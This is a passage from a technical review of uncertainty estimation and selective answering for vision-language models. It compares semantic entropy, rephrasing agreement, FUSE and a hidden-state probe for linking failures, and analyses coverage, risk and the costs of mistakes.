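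1. The VLM answers the same question about the same image several times. It samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers can differ.
2. A smaller language model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. The usual test is whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. The share of answers in group $g$ becomes that group's probability $p_g$, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

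$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g$$

Suppose we ask the model ten times which team a baseball player belongs to. Seven answers name the Yankees, two the Mets and one the Red Sox. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

The grouping matters because a model can word the same answer in several ways. If four of the seven answers were "Yankees" and three were "New York Yankees", a program that compared the strings would count four groups and calculate an entropy of 1.28.

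Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. An even split between two teams has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 above, even though the most common answer has only 50% of the votes instead of 70%. Using the largest group's share as the confidence score would rank these two questions in the opposite order.

This version needs only text. Another version weights each group by the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, so it has the same access problem as perplexity. Both versions depend on how random the sampling is, which customers may not be able to control. The user who quoted OpenAI's error message suspected that the service accepted the sampling settings for newer models and then ignored them.

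### Errors that repeat

If the model names the Mets ten times for a Yankees player, the entropy is zero, so the wrong answer gets the safest possible score. Zhang and Carlone show two similar cases from LLaVA-1.5, using a different score that also relies on variation among answers. The model dated an aircraft from 1930 to 1940, and it answered "1000" five times when asked how many calories a meal contained. Their uncertainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.03 and 0.10 respectively. The average token probability for the calorie answers was only 0.62, which was a warning sign despite the identical answers.

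More samples help only if the model has some chance of answering differently. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95, all ten of ten samples will contain it 60% of the time, and all fifty of fifty samples will contain it 8% of the time. If the probability is practically 1, taking more samples won't reveal the mistake.

Repeated errors also limit how far a stricter threshold can reduce the risk. With ten samples, semantic entropy can take at most 42 different values, and all the unanimous answers tie at zero. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions get unanimous answers and three of those are wrong. The strictest threshold then accepts all 60, for a risk of 5%. Coverage at 1% risk is zero because the score can't separate the three wrong answers from the other 57.

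### Agreement across rephrased questions

Changing the question may expose an error that mere repetition would not. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, reasoned that a model which has understood a question should give the same answer when someone asks it in other words. They generated the other wordings by working backwards from the answer:

1. The VLM answers the original question.
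2. A second, smaller model receives the image and that answer, and writes a question to which the answer would be correct. Khan and Fu trained this generator on the VQA v2 training set.
3. The VLM answers the new question.
4. After up to five new questions, the confidence score is the share of the VLM's answers that match the original one.

The new questions often aren't true rephrasings. For an image with the answer "water", the generator produced "what is the man surfing on?" but also "where is the surfboard?". The score therefore measures whether the VLM gives the same answer to several related questions, and a bad generated question can lower it unfairly.

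Khan and Fu tested the method on BLIP, a VLM with about 200 million parameters. Their datasets included OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and AdVQA, which has adversarial questions. They kept only the questions for which BLIP's answers agreed across a given number of rephrasings, ranked these by BLIP's confidence, and measured coverage at fixed risk.

| Rephrasings that must agree | OK-VQA, 10% risk | OK-VQA, 20% risk | AdVQA, 30% risk | AdVQA, 40% risk |
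|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 25% | 9% | 51% |
| At least 1 | 13% | 30% | 11% | 58% |
| At least 3 | 16% | 37% | 10% | 58% |
| All 5 | 19% | 44% | 4% | 53% |

Each coverage percentage for OK-VQA is a share of the questions that passed the agreement test, which makes coverage appear to rise steeply. About 40% of OK-VQA questions had five agreeing rephrasings, and 44% coverage of those is about 18% of the whole dataset. BLIP's confidence alone covered 25% at the same risk. The other questions were spread roughly evenly over the lower levels of agreement, so requiring only one agreeing rephrasing would cover about 26% of the dataset, practically no gain over confidence alone. A system might do better by using agreement to adjust the confidence threshold rather than to filter questions.

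Ranking by confidence also requires a score that many closed models don't provide. Without it, the system would have to answer every question that reached a given level of agreement. The paper's tables imply that if BLIP had answered every question where its answer stayed the same under all five rephrasings, its risk would have been between 40% and 45% on OK-VQA and between 50% and 55% on AdVQA. BLIP's error rate on all of AdVQA was a little over 56%, so requiring complete agreement would have reduced the risk only slightly.

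### FUSE: the input and the spread of answers

Zhang and Carlone distinguish two reasons to doubt an answer: the image and question may be ambiguous, or the model may lack the knowledge to answer. Their method, FUSE, estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately and then combines them. It needs hidden states and token probabilities, so it is for people who run the model themselves.

The estimate of ambiguity uses CLIP, which encodes each image or text as one fixed vector in a shared space. Zhang and Carlone trained an adapter that replaces this vector with a distribution, which is wide when the input could be placed in many parts of the space. The widths for the image and the text together give a first guess $m_0$ at the uncertainty, with variance $\sigma_0^2$. This guess doesn't depend on any answer.

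FUSE estimates missing knowledge from repeated answers. For each of $n$ answers, it takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token. It then measures the volume these vectors span, giving more weight to answers with low token probabilities. Similar answers have similar vectors and span little volume, so FUSE doesn't have to sort the answers into groups. After a correction for the number of answers and the length of the vectors, the logarithm of the volume gives a second estimate $\hat{u}$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$.

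Bayes' rule combines the two into an average in which the more precise estimate counts for more:

$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat{u}/\sigma_e^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_e^2}$$

If the uncertainty estimated from the input is 0.2 with a variance of 1, and the estimate from the answers is 1.0 with a variance of 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.84. FUSE adds a margin for the remaining uncertainty and abstains when the total exceeds a threshold.

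In the experiment, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters answered each question 50 times. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The results below are areas under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC), the average accuracy on the remaining questions as the system rejects more of the doubtful ones. Higher is better, and since accuracy is one minus risk, AURAC is in effect one minus AURC.

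| Method | VQA v2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| UMPIRE | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| EigenScore | 0.913 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.902 | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.899 | 0.741 | 0.705 |
| Agreement across rephrasings | 0.886 | 0.629 | 0.683 |
| LoFreeCP | 0.842 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| CLM | 0.818 | 0.693 | 0.642 |

UMPIRE and EigenScore also measure how widely the answers' hidden states spread. Length-normalised entropy averages token probabilities over the samples. The last two methods come from conformal prediction, a family of techniques for setting thresholds with statistical guarantees. FUSE had the best score on every dataset, but its lead over UMPIRE on OK-VQA was under one point. Semantic entropy was 4 to 5 points behind FUSE. Khan and Fu's method did worst on OK-VQA, where its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as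 guessing.

At a strict threshold, all these methods leave many questions unanswered. When FUSE accepted only 1% of LLaVA's wrong answers, it accepted 27% of the right ones on VQA v2, 20% on AdVQA and 9% on OK-VQA. Semantic entropy accepted 18%, 12% and 7%.

Zhang and Carlone also tested each half of FUSE alone. On OK-VQA, the spread of answers had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the full method. The input estimate had an AUROC of 0.23, so questions with higher ambiguity scores usually got better answers. Its AUROC was also below 0.5 on the other two datasets. Reversing its ranking on OK-VQA would have given 0.77, slightly better than the full method. Zhang and Carlone treat the improvement from combining the halves as support for their account of two sources of uncertainty, but that account is hard to reconcile with an ambiguity score that tends to be higher when answers are better.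 The score may reflect some other property of the questions.

Zhang and Carlone choose the threshold on 500 labelled questions and prove a limit on how far the risk for new questions of the same kind can exceed the target. The limit is loose at this sample size. If the target risk is 20% and the system answers 250 of the 500 questions, their formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the true risk is below about 34%.

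### How consistent the newest models are

BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are far weaker than the models of late 2026. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the questions include an image. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on repeated attempts.

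The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudged positions or directions, at 31%, and miscounted objects, at 23%, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning helped much less with perception errors than with errors on text.

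When a success on any of several attempts was enough, the same five models passed every family. Their errors were therefore intermittent, unlike LLaVA's 1940 aircraft error, and intermittent errors are the easiest to catch by asking again. Every wrong answer belongs to a family that the model failed, so if 3% of answers were wrong and 14% of families failed, about a fifth of the answers in the failed families were wrong. If a model got each question in those families wrong a fifth of the time, independently on each attempt, then after one mistake, five more attempts would all be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

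However, withholding every answer that varies would discard many correct ones, since about four-fifths of the answers in the failed families were right. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote over five attempts would be right 94% of the time, so it would be better to use the extra attempts to correct answers than to abstain.

The exam probably overstates how erratic errors are in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose tasks that need no specialist knowledge, and a model that has learned a false fact would probably vary its answer less. The exam also compares answers with a key, which a deployed system lacks. Such a system could check agreement only across repeats and rewordings, because changing the objects in a picture may also change the right answer.

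### The cost in extra runs

| Method | Answers from the VLM per question | Other computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | None | Token probabilities |
| Agreement across five rephrasings | 6 | Five questions from a small generator | Text |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 10 | Up to 45 comparisons of meaning | Text |
| FUSE as tested | 50 | One pass through CLIP and the adapter | Hidden states and token probabilities |

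Zhang and Carlone also gave semantic entropy 50 samples, so its scores in their comparison took five times as much sampling as the ten-sample version. They varied the number of samples from 2 to 50 on VQA v2 and found that AUROC generally rose for every method, and that FUSE needed fewer samples than most to do well. Someone who runs an open model can process the image once and reuse the result for every sample, so repeating short answers takes fairly little computation. With a reasoning model, each new answer also requires a new chain of reasoning, which is often much longer than the answer.

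Another option for closed models is to check the answer with a different model. *Leveraging Data to Say No* uses CLIP to compare the VLM's text with captions of similar images from a stored collection, and rejects the text if it matches those captions no better than plausible false alternatives do. The premise is that two models with different encoders are unlikely to make the same mistake. If so, CLIP could reject an error even when the VLM repeats it every time. The paper does not apply this method to open questions.

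## Recognising a picture but not recalling the facts: a probe for linking failures

Asking a model the same question many times can show that it is unsure, but not why it made a mistake. Ashok and colleagues tried to isolate one reason. When they asked LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, in what year Stonehenge gained legal protection, it correctly answered 1882. When they showed it a picture of Stonehenge and asked the same about "the landmark in the image", it answered 1970. A model makes a linking failure when it recognises Stonehenge and knows the date but does not connect the picture to the date. Ashok and colleagues built a set of questions meant to exclude every other kind of mistake, then trained a probe to detect linking failures.

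### Filtering out the other causes

The entities come from four image collections: CIFAR100 (everyday things such as beetles and trains), Food101 (dishes), Landmarks (famous places) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For the first three, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote short questions and answers, partly from Wikipedia. It then discarded questions that it answered wrongly or that seemed to have several answers. Each remaining question has a textual version that names the entity ("Where is the Eiffel Tower located?") and a visual version that doesn't ("Where is the object in the image located?"). The MNIST questions are additions and multiplications, such as "5 + 17 =" in the textual version and "the digit in the image + 17 =" in the visual version.

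A wrong answer to a visual question could also mean that the model didn't recognise the entity or never knew the fact. Ashok and colleagues therefore ran three checks on each VLM and kept a question only if it passed them all:

1. The VLM correctly names the entity in the image.
2. The VLM answers the textual version correctly when it also sees the image, so it knows the fact.
3. The VLM answers the visual version wrongly when it sees an uninformative image, so it can't guess the answer from the wording. This check used black, white, random-noise and empty images and took the most common of the four answers.

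Every VLM therefore has its own set of questions. 1,556 CIFAR100 items remained for GPT-4o mini, while no Landmarks items remained for one version of InstructBLIP. The average was about 792 items per combination of model and dataset, excluding the three combinations with fewer than 100.

Three of the researchers checked a sample of 99 questions and judged about 91% of the reference answers correct. They agreed well on the Landmarks answers but only slightly on the CIFAR100 ones. Some questions also make little sense when asked about a picture. One CIFAR100 question asks which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska (the Dalton Highway). The entity is "road", so the visual version would have to ask about the road in the picture. That road is almost certainly a different one, so a wrong answer would not be a linking failure.

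### Half the facts

On the questions that passed, the seven VLMs got 84.70% right when the text named the entity and the image was uninformative, but 42.05% when only the image identified it. These figures use the containment rule. Exact matching lowers both scores but keeps their ratio similar. The gap was widest on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28%. The models could read the digit and do the arithmetic separately, but usually couldn't do both in one step.

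The checks make the gap wider than it would be on ordinary questions. The second check keeps only questions the model answers correctly when given the name, which pushes the textual score towards 100%. The third removes questions the model can guess without recognising anything, which lowers the visual score. Both checks are needed to isolate linking failures, but the 42% does not estimate how often these models answer users' questions correctly.

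The LLaVA and InstructBLIP models date from 2023, and the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Ashok and colleagues took the wide gap in GPT-4o as a sign that larger models and datasets alone would not solve the problem, but other measurements cast doubt on this conclusion.

### The gap in other and newer models

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA, a set of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each about images from Wikipedia. Both groups counted only entities that the model had named correctly from the picture, but they did not require it to know the fact asked about. The accuracy with text therefore measures how much the model knows.

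| Model | Images | Accuracy with the name in text | Accuracy with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PopVQA | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | PopVQA | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | PopVQA | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wikipedia | 30% | 19% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Wikipedia | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 77% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Wikipedia | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Wikipedia | 49% | 53% |

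With pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 61% of its accuracy on text in one study and 63% in the other. GPT-4o kept 95%, far more than the results of Ashok and colleagues suggest. That study's stricter filters, arithmetic questions and string matching may explain part of the difference, but nobody has compared the two tests directly.

Venhoff and colleagues link the size of the gap to training. Gemma 3 was trained on images and text together from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL was trained on images for unusually long. LLaVA attaches a vision encoder to a finished language model with much less training. For LLaVA-style models, the text results on Wikipedia images come from the original language model, so the gap could include knowledge lost in later training. Cohen's group used the same VLM for both the image and text versions and found a similar gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so this loss is probably small for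 that model.

Venhoff and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering. Pixtral-Large's accuracy with pictures rose from 56% to 71%, one point below its accuracy with text under the same instructions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy with pictures fell by one point. Once a model has written down the entity's name, it can recall the fact from text. Ashok and colleagues object that this takes extra tokens, and that a model may name the wrong object in a crowded image.

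An average gap of zero doesn't rule out linking failures on individual questions. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models question by question, including Gemma-3-12B, which had shown no gap on the Wikipedia images. In 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the entity, got the visual question wrong, and got it right once the question named the entity. Different questions may explain part of the contrast. Pictures also sometimes help, and these gains can cancel out losses in an average. Cohen and colleagues mention an athlete whose French team uniform gave away his language. However, Vo and colleagues tested recognition with yes-or-no questions, which are easier than naming the entity, so some of their cases may be failures of recognition rather than linking.

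Measurements on the larger models of 2026 don't separate recognition from recall. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues at Meta (2026) scored long answers to questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Naming the subject in the question raised the score by 6.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 15.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.0 for GPT-5.4. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that supplying entity names raised accuracy on questions about the input image by about 39%. They blame poor recognition, but a name would help just as much if the model had recognised the entity and failed to recall the fact. These results show that models are still less accurate when only the picture identifies the subject, but not how much of the loss is due to linking failures.

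### Inside LLaVA-Vicuna-7B

To see where linking fails, Ashok and colleagues made the questions multiple choice, so the first token of the answer, a letter, showed whether it was right. They then applied the output matrix $U$ and the softmax to the hidden state after every layer, not just the last, to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. When the model answered correctly, the probability of the chosen letter rose mostly between layers 15 and 25 of the 32. In failures, it tended to rise later and ended lower.

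Ashok and colleagues also ran each question twice, once with the picture alone and once with the picture and the name. At every layer they computed the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The hidden states were less similar in failures than in successes, and the difference grew with depth. They infer that in failures the hidden state lacks the information needed to trigger recall. But the questions had already passed the second check, so the run with the name usually ends in the right answer. The two runs therefore usually end in the same answer when the picture alone is enough, and in different answers when it isn't. That alone would make the last layers differ more in failures.

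Interventions in the model give stronger evidence. Cohen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the subject of a picture and, at a single layer, replaced the image's hidden states with those from a picture of someone or something else. When the swap came at or before about layer 20, the model usually named the substitute. When it came later, the model named the original, so by then the identity had passed to the text positions. They concluded that too few layers remain to recall facts about the subject. They also noticed that models asked for a person's spouse or parent often named the person in the picture.

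Venhoff and colleagues propose a different reason why late recognition does harm. When a language model reads a name, its early layers look up facts about it. LLaVA recognises a picture only in the middle layers, after that lookup would happen. To test this explanation, they took questions that the original language model got right and the VLM got wrong, and copied the language model's early-layer outputs for the name into the VLM. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. The missed lookup is evidently part of the problem, but about two-thirds of the failures remained.

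### The layer-20 probe and its accuracy

Ashok and colleagues' warning system uses the hidden state after layer 20, in the middle of the range of layers where correct answers gain most of their probability. They recorded this state while LLaVA-Vicuna-7B answered the visual questions, then trained a linear probe on it to predict which answers were wrong. On the filtered questions, a wrong answer counts as a linking failure.

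The main baseline learns a threshold on the perplexity of the answer and flags any answer above it. A simpler baseline always predicts the more common outcome in the dataset. The OKVQA questions did not go through the three checks, so for them the task is to predict wrong answers of any kind. The table gives the share of answers that each method classified correctly.

| Dataset | Probe | Perplexity | Majority class |
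|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 54.97% | 81.46% |
| CIFAR100 | 98.07% | 64.98% | 64.01% |
| Food101 | 94.61% | 67.66% | 66.47% |
| Landmarks | 92.55% | 68.32% | 52.80% |
| OKVQA | 64.32% | 60.16% | 51.34% |

Perplexity scored 54.97% on MNIST, although a threshold extreme enough to flag everything or nothing could have matched the majority class at 81.46%. The threshold was therefore badly placed for these questions, and the probe's 44-point lead there exaggerates its advantage. On CIFAR100 and Food101, perplexity beat the majority class by about one point.

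The test sets were probably small. The three MNIST percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 151, and the same is true for CIFAR100 with 414 answers, Food101 with 167 and Landmarks with 161. If those are the true sizes, the probe made one mistake on MNIST and twelve on Landmarks. Even with so few questions, its lead over perplexity on the filtered data is too large to be due to chance.

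The test questions may also have appeared in the probe's training data. Ashok and colleagues paired each question with five images of the entity but do not report how they split the data for training and testing. If images for the same question were in both sets, the probe could do well by memorising which questions the model tends to miss. On MNIST, it might also have learned to distinguish easy sums from hard multiplications. In either case, a high score would reveal little about whether the model had linked the picture to the fact.

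### The fall to 64% on ordinary questions

The paper's headline figures, an accuracy above 92% and an average lead of 25 points over the next best baseline, exclude OKVQA. On that dataset, the probe beat perplexity by about four points and misclassified more than a third of the answers.

One explanation is that OKVQA contains many kinds of mistake. A model may misread the picture, lack the fact, or reason badly from a fact it has recalled. In the filtered data, the probe only had to separate linking failures from correct answers. Vo and colleagues tested probes on four newer models, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing scores the share of positive cases. When the model had recognised the entity, a probe on the hidden states at the end of the question predicted correct answers with a score of 62.7, where guessing would get 29.6. On the harder task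 of separating facts the model failed to recall from facts it didn't know, the best probe scored only 53.5, where guessing would get 49.8. Hidden states were therefore useful for predicting that an answer would be wrong, but almost useless for identifying which of these two causes was responsible.

The other explanation for the fall is a change of data. Ashok and colleagues trained a probe on CIFAR100, Food101 and Landmarks and applied it to OKVQA without retraining, but they don't make clear whether the 64.32% comes from that probe or from one trained on OKVQA. If the probe was trained on OKVQA, the fall would mean that ordinary mistakes are hard to detect even with suitable examples. Otherwise, some of the fall could come from unfamiliar questions, and training on labelled OKVQA answers might recover it. Unfamiliar data does matter, since in the study's tests on datasets the probe had not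 trained on, 17% to 39% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Before or after the answer

Ashok and colleagues call their probe an early warning, but they describe its input in two incompatible ways. They introduce their analysis as a study of the last input token, then write that the probe uses the hidden state of the "final output token". They kept both descriptions in the version published in November 2025.

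A probe on the hidden state of the last input token can run before the model generates anything, so it could stop a bad answer in advance, but it would have to predict the failure from the picture and the question alone. Once the answer is complete, a probe on the hidden state of the final output token could also use information about what the model wrote, and could learn, for example, that certain answers are usually wrong. The system could still withhold the answer, but the warning would come no earlier than one from perplexity, which also needs the finished answer.

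## Perplexity, probe and their average on four datasets

Ashok and colleagues used perplexity, their layer-20 probe and the average of the two to decide which of LLaVA-Vicuna-7B's answers to give and which to withhold, and reported coverage and risk on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the other three and applied it without retraining. The CIFAR100 probe, for example, was trained on dishes, landmarks and the general questions of OKVQA. They left out the MNIST arithmetic questions.

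| Dataset | Coverage, perplexity | Coverage, probe | Coverage, average | Risk, perplexity | Risk, probe | Risk, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 43.52% | 52.41% | 52.12% | 22.86% | 23.22% | 22.33% |
| Food101 | 56.78% | 59.18% | 60.38% | 15.85% | 16.83% | 15.90% |
| Landmarks | 51.92% | 54.28% | 53.78% | 29.42% | 31.12% | 29.33% |
| OKVQA | 57.97% | 66.58% | 59.02% | 42.08% | 39.23% | 41.53% |

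For comparison, the majority-class figures in the study's accuracy table imply that the model got about 36% of the CIFAR100 questions wrong, 34% of the Food101 questions, and roughly half of the questions in the other two datasets. All three methods therefore reduce risk on all four datasets, but about 40% of the remaining answers on OKVQA are still wrong.

### The headline gain

According to the abstract, the probes increased coverage by 7.87% and reduced risk by 0.9%. These figures are means of relative changes, although the abstract labels them "absolute", which for coverage would mean a difference in percentage points. On CIFAR100, for example, coverage was 43.52% with perplexity and 52.12% with the average method, an absolute increase of 8.60 percentage points and a relative increase of 19.76%.

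| Dataset | Coverage, relative change | Coverage, points | Risk, relative change | Risk, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | +19.76% | +8.60 | −2.31% | −0.53 |
| Food101 | +6.34% | +3.60 | +0.31% | +0.05 |
| Landmarks | +3.58% | +1.86 | −0.30% | −0.09 |
| OKVQA | +1.81% | +1.05 | −1.30% | −0.55 |
| Mean | +7.87% | +3.78 | −0.90% | −0.28 |

The average method raised coverage by 3.78 percentage points and lowered risk by 0.28. More than half of the coverage gain came from CIFAR100.

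The body of the paper gives a different figure for the same gain, 10.4%, which doesn't follow from the table. The mean relative gain is 7.87% over all four datasets and 9.89% without OKVQA. Comparing perplexity with the probe, instead of with the average, gives 11.0%. The version that Ashok and colleagues published at EMNLP in November 2025 has the same abstract and table, and the same sentence with the 10.4% figure.

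The abstract also credits the gain to "the probes" on "a visual question answering task", although the average method achieved it on four datasets. On OKVQA, the probe alone did better than the headline result, with 8.61 points more coverage and 2.85 points less risk than perplexity. The paper's discussion omits this result and describes the probes as having higher coverage with marginally higher risk, which is true of the other three datasets. It recommends the average.

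### Right and wrong answers per 1,000 questions

Multiplying coverage by risk gives the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. For perplexity on OKVQA, this is 0.5797 × 0.4208, or 244 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The model answers 580 of those 1,000 questions, so the other 336 answers are right. The table lists right answers, then wrong answers, per 1,000 questions.

| Dataset | Perplexity | Probe | Average |
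|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 336 right, 99 wrong | 402 right, 122 wrong | 405 right, 116 wrong |
| Food101 | 478 right, 90 wrong | 492 right, 100 wrong | 508 right, 96 wrong |
| Landmarks | 366 right, 153 wrong | 374 right, 169 wrong | 380 right, 158 wrong |
| OKVQA | 336 right, 244 wrong | 405 right, 261 wrong | 345 right, 245 wrong |

On the three filtered datasets, the average gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the probe, so at these thresholds it was better however heavily mistakes are penalized. This is harder to see from the coverage and risk figures on CIFAR100 and Landmarks, where the probe has slightly higher coverage.

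On OKVQA, by contrast, the probe had higher coverage and lower risk than both of the other methods, but it also gave the most wrong answers. Compared with perplexity, it gave 69 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions. Wrong answers made up a fifth of this net increase, compared with 42% of perplexity's answers, so the probe had a lower error rate despite making more errors.

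Traub and colleagues distinguish selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, from generalized risk, the number of wrong answers divided by all questions. On OKVQA, switching from perplexity to the probe lowers selective risk from 42.1% to 39.2% but raises generalized risk from 24.4% to 26.1%. Someone deciding whether to trust a displayed answer needs the selective risk, while a hospital estimating how many patients will receive a wrong answer needs the generalized risk.

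The counts are also relevant to whether the probe that reached 64.32% accuracy on OKVQA was trained on that dataset, which the study leaves unclear. A detector is correct when it gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. If two detectors judge the same answers, the gap in their accuracy therefore equals the gap in right minus wrong answers given, as a share of all the answers. Right answers given outnumber wrong ones by 143 with the probe and by 92 with perplexity, which puts the probe 5.2 points ahead. The accuracy table puts it only 4.2 points ahead, so the two tables must use different probes, thresholds or questions.

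### How the average was formed

Ashok and colleagues write that they average the two methods' "predictions", which probably means graded scores rather than yes-or-no flags. Averaging flags would produce a tie whenever the methods disagreed. If the system always answered on a tie, its coverage would be at least as high as the more permissive method's, and if it always abstained, no higher than the stricter method's. On three of the four datasets, the average's coverage instead falls between those of the two methods.

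In that case the two scores had to share a scale, and the choice of scale affects how much each method counts, because even with equal weights, the score that varies more has more influence on the ranking. This may explain why the average lost most of the probe's advantage on OKVQA, where its results are close to perplexity's. On CIFAR100, the average's coverage is almost the same as the probe's. The paper does not report the scale or try other weights.

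### What a mistake costs

Effective reliability, the measure that Whitehead and colleagues proposed, subtracts a penalty $c$ for each wrong answer. Each cell in the table gives the total for 1,000 questions, calculated from the OKVQA results. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to required confidences of 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Perplexity | Probe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
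| 0.5 | 214 | 274 | 223 |
| 1 | 92 | 143 | 100 |
| 3 | −396 | −379 | −390 |
| 5 | −884 | −901 | −880 |
| 9 | −1,860 | −1,946 | −1,861 |

Of the three methods, the probe scores highest up to a penalty of about 3.7 per mistake, the average from there to about 8, and perplexity above that. But a system that never answers scores zero, which is better than all three once the penalty exceeds about 1.55 times the reward for a right answer.

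The formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* leads to the same limit directly from coverage and risk. For a required confidence $\tau$, the value per question is

$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau)$$

The value is positive only if the accuracy of the answers given exceeds $\tau$. That accuracy is 60.8% for the probe, 58.5% for the average and 57.9% for perplexity, so none of them helps a user who requires 75% confidence. Similarly, in that paper's text-only experiments on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, a trained selector scored higher than a filter based on the model's own confidence but lower than always abstaining.

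When the penalty for a wrong answer is very small, the system should answer every question. About half of the OKVQA answers are wrong, so answering everything scores better than using the probe there when the penalty is below roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The probe is therefore the best choice on OKVQA for penalties between about 0.5 and 1.55, including a penalty of 1, where a wrong answer cancels out a right one.

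The filtered datasets tolerate higher penalties because the model makes fewer mistakes on them. The average stays above zero up to a penalty of about 3.5 on CIFAR100, 5.3 on Food101 and 2.4 on Landmarks. It beats perplexity throughout those ranges, except on Food101 at penalties above 5.

All these comparisons hold the thresholds fixed. A developer who expected a penalty of 5 on OKVQA would choose a much stricter threshold and give only the most trusted answers. The methods could rank differently at that threshold, but the study reports only one pair of numbers per method, which isn't enough to tell.

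### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A method's coverage and risk depend on how well it ranks the answers and where its threshold is set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, illustrate the problem with two models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the first model gets 4.95% right and 0.05% wrong, and the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

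They solve this by comparing risks at matched coverage. If one method answered $k$ questions, the evaluator takes the other method's $k$ highest-confidence answers and counts the errors in each set. Both methods have then abstained equally often, so the one with fewer errors selected better answers.

A short calculation shows why this works when the methods judge the same model's answers. Let $r_0$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, $c$ the coverage (not the penalty above) and $G$ the share of withheld answers that are wrong. The model's errors are either given or withheld, so $r_0 = c\,r + (1-c)\,G$, and therefore

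$$r = \frac{r_0 - (1-c)\,G}{c}$$

At the same coverage, $r_0$ and $c$ are the same for both methods, so the risk depends only on $G$. If the coverages differ, a difference in risk reflects both how well each method chooses answers and how many it shows. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong answers shown without improving any decision. It also leaves the risk unchanged on average.

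Random withholding lets us compare the two OKVQA results at the same coverage. If the probe's system also withheld answers at random until its coverage fell from 66.58% to perplexity's 57.97%, its expected risk would stay at 39.23%. Per 1,000 questions, it would give about 352 right and 227 wrong answers, compared with perplexity's 336 and 244. A stricter threshold on the probe should do at least as well as random withholding. The probe is therefore the better method on OKVQA at perplexity's coverage, and it gave more wrong answers because it answered more questions.

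This argument works only when one method has both higher coverage and lower risk. On CIFAR100, the probe answered 89 more questions per 1,000 than perplexity, but its risk was 0.36 points higher. To match the probe's coverage, perplexity would have to answer 89 more questions per 1,000, and we don't know how many of those answers would be wrong. Perplexity's risk could be anywhere from 19%, if none were wrong, to 36%, if all were. The probe's risk of 23.22% is within this range, so the probe is better at that coverage only if more than about a quarter of perplexity's extra answers would be wrong. The same problem arises on Food101 and Landmarks.

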